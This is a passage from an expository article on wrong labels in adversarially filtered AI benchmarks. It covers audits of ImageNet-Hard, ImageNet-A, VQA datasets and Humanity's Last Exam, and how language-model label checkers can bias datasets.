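About half of the 10,980 images in ImageNet-Hard come from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could check them against ReImageNet. For 32% of the images checked, none of the benchmark's accepted answers was correct. The images from other sources include sketches and photographs of household objects in odd positions. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, judged 41% of the labels in a sample of these images to be wrong.

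Correcting the labels can remove points as well as add them. When Guo accepted ReImageNet's classes as well as the original answers, the best classifier's accuracy on the ImageNet half rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo left out images with no ImageNet object and accepted only objects that the annotators had found, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. Under this second rule, 26% of the classifier's former errors became correct, but 13% of its former correct answers became errors because they had matched a label for something that was not in the picture. The ranking of the 103 models changed little, and none of the top ten moved more than two places.

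ImageNet-A did much better in the audit. The same annotator checked 200 of its photographs, marked 60 as unclear, and judged 10% of the other 140 to have a wrong label (95% interval 5% to 16%). That is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole. The error rate across all 200 would be 7% if every unclear photograph were labeled correctly and 37% if none were. The annotator also missed 4 of 14 wrong labels on control images with known answers, and correcting for that raises the 10% estimate to 14%. The audit found no sign that wrong labels are more common in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet, but it was too small to rule out a moderate increase.

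This is partly because ImageNet-A's filter networks could choose among only 200 classes. If they could choose among all 1,000, ImageNet-A's rule would let through about 30% of the mislabelled validation images of those 200 classes and 5% of the correctly labelled ones. With only 200 choices, it lets through about 9% and 2%. The restriction makes the filter look about three times as strict, but it reduces both kinds of image by roughly the same proportion, because it rules out confusions with the other 800 classes whether or not the label is right.

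The restricted answers cannot explain the whole result, because 24.1% of the images that passed ImageNet-A's rule still had wrong labels, compared with 6.5% of all validation images in the same classes. The researchers' manual selection probably removed many of the errors. Guo identified this step as a difference between the test and the released dataset but did not measure its effect. ImageNet-A's photographs also came from other sources, including a wildlife site whose users may have labelled their pictures more accurately.

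Even an ordinary rate of label errors matters once models do well. The best of Guo's classifiers scored 91.5% on a sample of 600 ImageNet-A photographs. If about a tenth of the labels are wrong, a classifier that always named the right object would score around 90%. At this level, ImageNet-A scores can no longer show much difference between a very good classifier and a perfect one. Label errors don't explain the very low scores of 2019, because at that rate they could account for only about a tenth of the photographs that ResNet-50 missed.

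### Known objects among the anomalies, and disputed answers

An ImageNet-O picture is in effect wrongly labeled if it contains an object from the 1,000 known classes. A classifier should be confident about such a picture, but the test counts it as an anomaly that should get low confidence. Choosing pictures that ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known class would tend to collect these errors. Guo reports that Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023) inspected ImageNet-O and found objects from the known classes in 20% of its images.

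That high error rate does not explain the poor scores. Suppose a detector ranked the 1,600 genuine anomalies ahead of everything else but could not tell the other 400 from ordinary pictures. Its area under the precision-recall curve would still be about 87%, while the classifiers that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored at most about 25%.

Annotators removed about 40% of *NaturalBench*'s candidate pairs. If they hadn't, many of the apparent model failures would have been faults in the test. When a caption fits both photographs, for instance, CLIP can reasonably score the "wrong" pairing higher.

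Guo also looked for the effect in visual question answering, using VQA v2, a dataset in which ten people answered each question. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten gave it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of a sample of 50,000 questions, but for 66% of the questions that all six vision-language models failed. One question asked why an animal's stripe looked the way it did. Only one person had given the official answer, "photoshop", while others suggested a birth defect or mixed breeding.

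AdVQA, whose writers tried to fool a model, did not follow this pattern. Guo expected it to have more disputed answers than VQA v2 but found fewer, 10.5% compared with 19.2%, probably because AdVQA's checkers also removed questions that nobody could answer from the photograph. Guo suggested this explanation only after seeing the result, but it fits Sheng and colleagues' finding that people scored higher on AdVQA than on VQA v2. Selecting questions that fool a model need not fill a dataset with disputed answers if people check each question as well as the model's answer.

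### Annotator disagreement and the penalty on the filter model

Text datasets have the same problem, but wrong labels are harder to identify because people often disagree about what a sentence implies. Human accuracy fell when Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied how this depends on the filter model. They adapted AFLite to filter only the test examples of four datasets, ran it with 18 filter models, and tested each model on every filtered set.

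Stronger filter models left examples on which the original annotators had agreed less often. The examples that AFLite removed in its first round had high agreement, whichever model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues point out that examples with low agreement may be mislabelled, truly ambiguous or difficult for careless readers. Scoring each answer against a single majority label counts a model's disagreement with that label as an error in all three cases. The researchers suggest collecting more labels for these examples and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide.

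Filtering also made it harder to compare models. Most scored between 80% and 90% on unfiltered MultiNLI, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. On both natural language inference datasets, nearly all the scores after filtering fell between 35% and 45%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. A few examples, many of them contentious, could therefore change the models' ranking.

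A filtered test is also unfair to the model used to filter it. Phang and colleagues trained the filter and the tested model separately, but when both started from the same pretrained network, the tested model usually dropped several places in the ranking and never rose. Adversarial NLI penalised RoBERTa in a similar way.

The clearest case among images is ImageNet-Hard. The version of CLIP used to select its pictures ranked last among Guo's 103 models, behind AlexNet, although it gets 75.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right and AlexNet only 56.5%. Correcting the labels barely changed CLIP's rank, so the penalty for the model used in selection is separate from the problem of wrong labels.

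Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial test sets in general. They argue that these sets guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities a test should measure, and that the remedy is better test design and more reliable labels. Phang and colleagues' results support this view for strict automatic filtering, but are weaker evidence against datasets like AdVQA, where people checked that each question had an answer. However, this checking does not remove the penalty on the filter model.

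### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam used model failures to select expert-level questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of its paper in *Nature*, explains that language models had passed 90% on popular tests, which left little room to measure progress. The organisers, who include Hendrycks, collected 2,500 difficult questions from experts in many fields. They discarded a question with a single exact answer if a leading model got it right (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

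A question with a wrong official answer passes this screen easily, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Human reviewers were supposed to catch these errors, but the guidelines allotted three to five minutes per review and did not require reviewers to check an answer if that would take longer than five. Errors were therefore most likely to survive in the questions that were hardest to verify.

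In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientific research, checked the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted version of the test.

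In *HLE-Verified*, a later audit covering every subject, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check each question, its official answer and the reasoning behind it. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Many revisions corrected only the reasoning or the notation, and the unsettled questions may be sound, so it does not follow that only 27% of the answers were right.

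In one case, the question was about speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by letting a smaller one propose words. The main model accepts a proposed word with probability

$$r=\min\left(1,\frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right)$$

where the two probabilities are those that the main model and the smaller one give to the word. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The official answer was "less than 1", because rounding on the hardware can make the two calculations differ slightly. A model that gave the textbook answer would have failed, which is just what the screen rewarded.

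Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions:

| Accuracy | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

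"Edited" means the experts changed the question or the official answer. GPT-5.2 gained 10.0 points overall and 38.0 on the edited questions, which implies these made up about 26% of the test. Most other models' figures give nearly the same share. The revisions raised every model's score but barely changed their ranking, as Guo found with ImageNet-Hard. Stronger models have come out since.

The revised scores may be somewhat too high because language models were used in the audit. Experts used eight model attempts at each question to help find doubtful answers, and some of the repairs were proposed by models. Human experts made the final decisions, but they may have been more likely to re-examine answers that differed from the models' answers. This could explain why GPT-5.2 got about 40% of the unedited questions right and 52.5% of the edited ones. The gap may also exist because the unedited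 group still contains wrong answers among the questions that the experts could not settle.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created the exam, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. It is one of nine tests in the index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### Using language models to check the labels

Checking labels by hand is slow, so dataset builders may want to use language models instead. But a model may reject correct labels because its answers differ from them. This would be the opposite of the bias created by selecting examples that models fail on, which keeps wrong labels for the same reason.

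Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on grammar questions. Each question is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model answers correctly if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. They used 348 English pairs and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by at least 12 people. Three language models checked every pair, either by choosing the better sentence or by rating each sentence separately.

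When the checkers chose between the two English sentences, they agreed with the majority of people on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose official label most people did not support, while a single person caught 47%. Because most of the labels were right, a checker that nearly always accepted the official label would agree with people on most pairs and still miss the errors.

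Tang and Qu then compared the pairs a checker had flagged with those it had accepted, using only pairs whose labels people supported. Ten open language models scored 18.9 points lower on the flagged pairs. In one French pair, 92% of the judges preferred "matériaux" to "médiums" as the word for oil, acrylic and watercolour paint. Every checker flagged this pair, and only two of the ten models preferred the intended word. Deleting every pair the main checker flagged raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, whereas deleting the same number of random pairs made no difference.

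Part of the gap comes from pairs that are difficult for anyone. Pairs flagged by a single person were also 13.7 points harder for the models. The gap was larger for every checker in the main experiment, so language models seem to share errors that the general difficulty of a pair doesn't explain. A repeat in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points. The study covers only grammar, and the models it scored had at most 9 billion parameters, so the size of the bias may differ for other tasks and larger models.

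On images, model checkers erred mostly by missing wrong labels. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge labels and counted a label as wrong only when both objected. Together they found about two-thirds of the wrong labels in a sample of screened ImageNet pictures, but only 1 of the 14 that the annotator had found in ImageNet-A. A checker's record on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

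### What a builder can do

The most direct remedy is to relabel the examples that the screen selects before treating them as hard. Guo did this for 5,735 ImageNet validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified. On average, 36 other classifiers scored 22% on these images. Guo then kept only the 444 images that both relabellings confirmed as showing the labelled object and no other object from the 1,000 classes. The same 36 classifiers averaged 44% on these, compared with 79% on the full validation set. The checked images were still much harder than ordinary ones, but the unchecked set made the classifiers look considerably worse.

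If relabelling everything costs too much, a builder can have people check a random sample and publish the error rate next to the scores. If the error rate is about 10%, a sample of about 400 examples gives a margin of roughly three percentage points either way. Guo also suggests running the same screen on a dataset that people have already relabelled, which gives a warning before anyone collects new data. If the screen restricts the possible answers, the builder should repeat that test with the full list, because restricting them can make the screen look stricter than it is.

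Language models can help people decide which examples to review first. Tang and Qu recommend sending the flagged examples to human judges instead of deleting them, since many will be valid and especially difficult for models. The sample used to estimate the error rate should still include examples the models accepted, because model checkers miss many wrong labels.

Dataset builders can also reduce the unfairness to any one model by using filter models from several families. Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the scores of the models that filtered it. They note that combining filter models would take more resources and would not resolve disputed labels, because agreement on labels was low with every filter model they tried.
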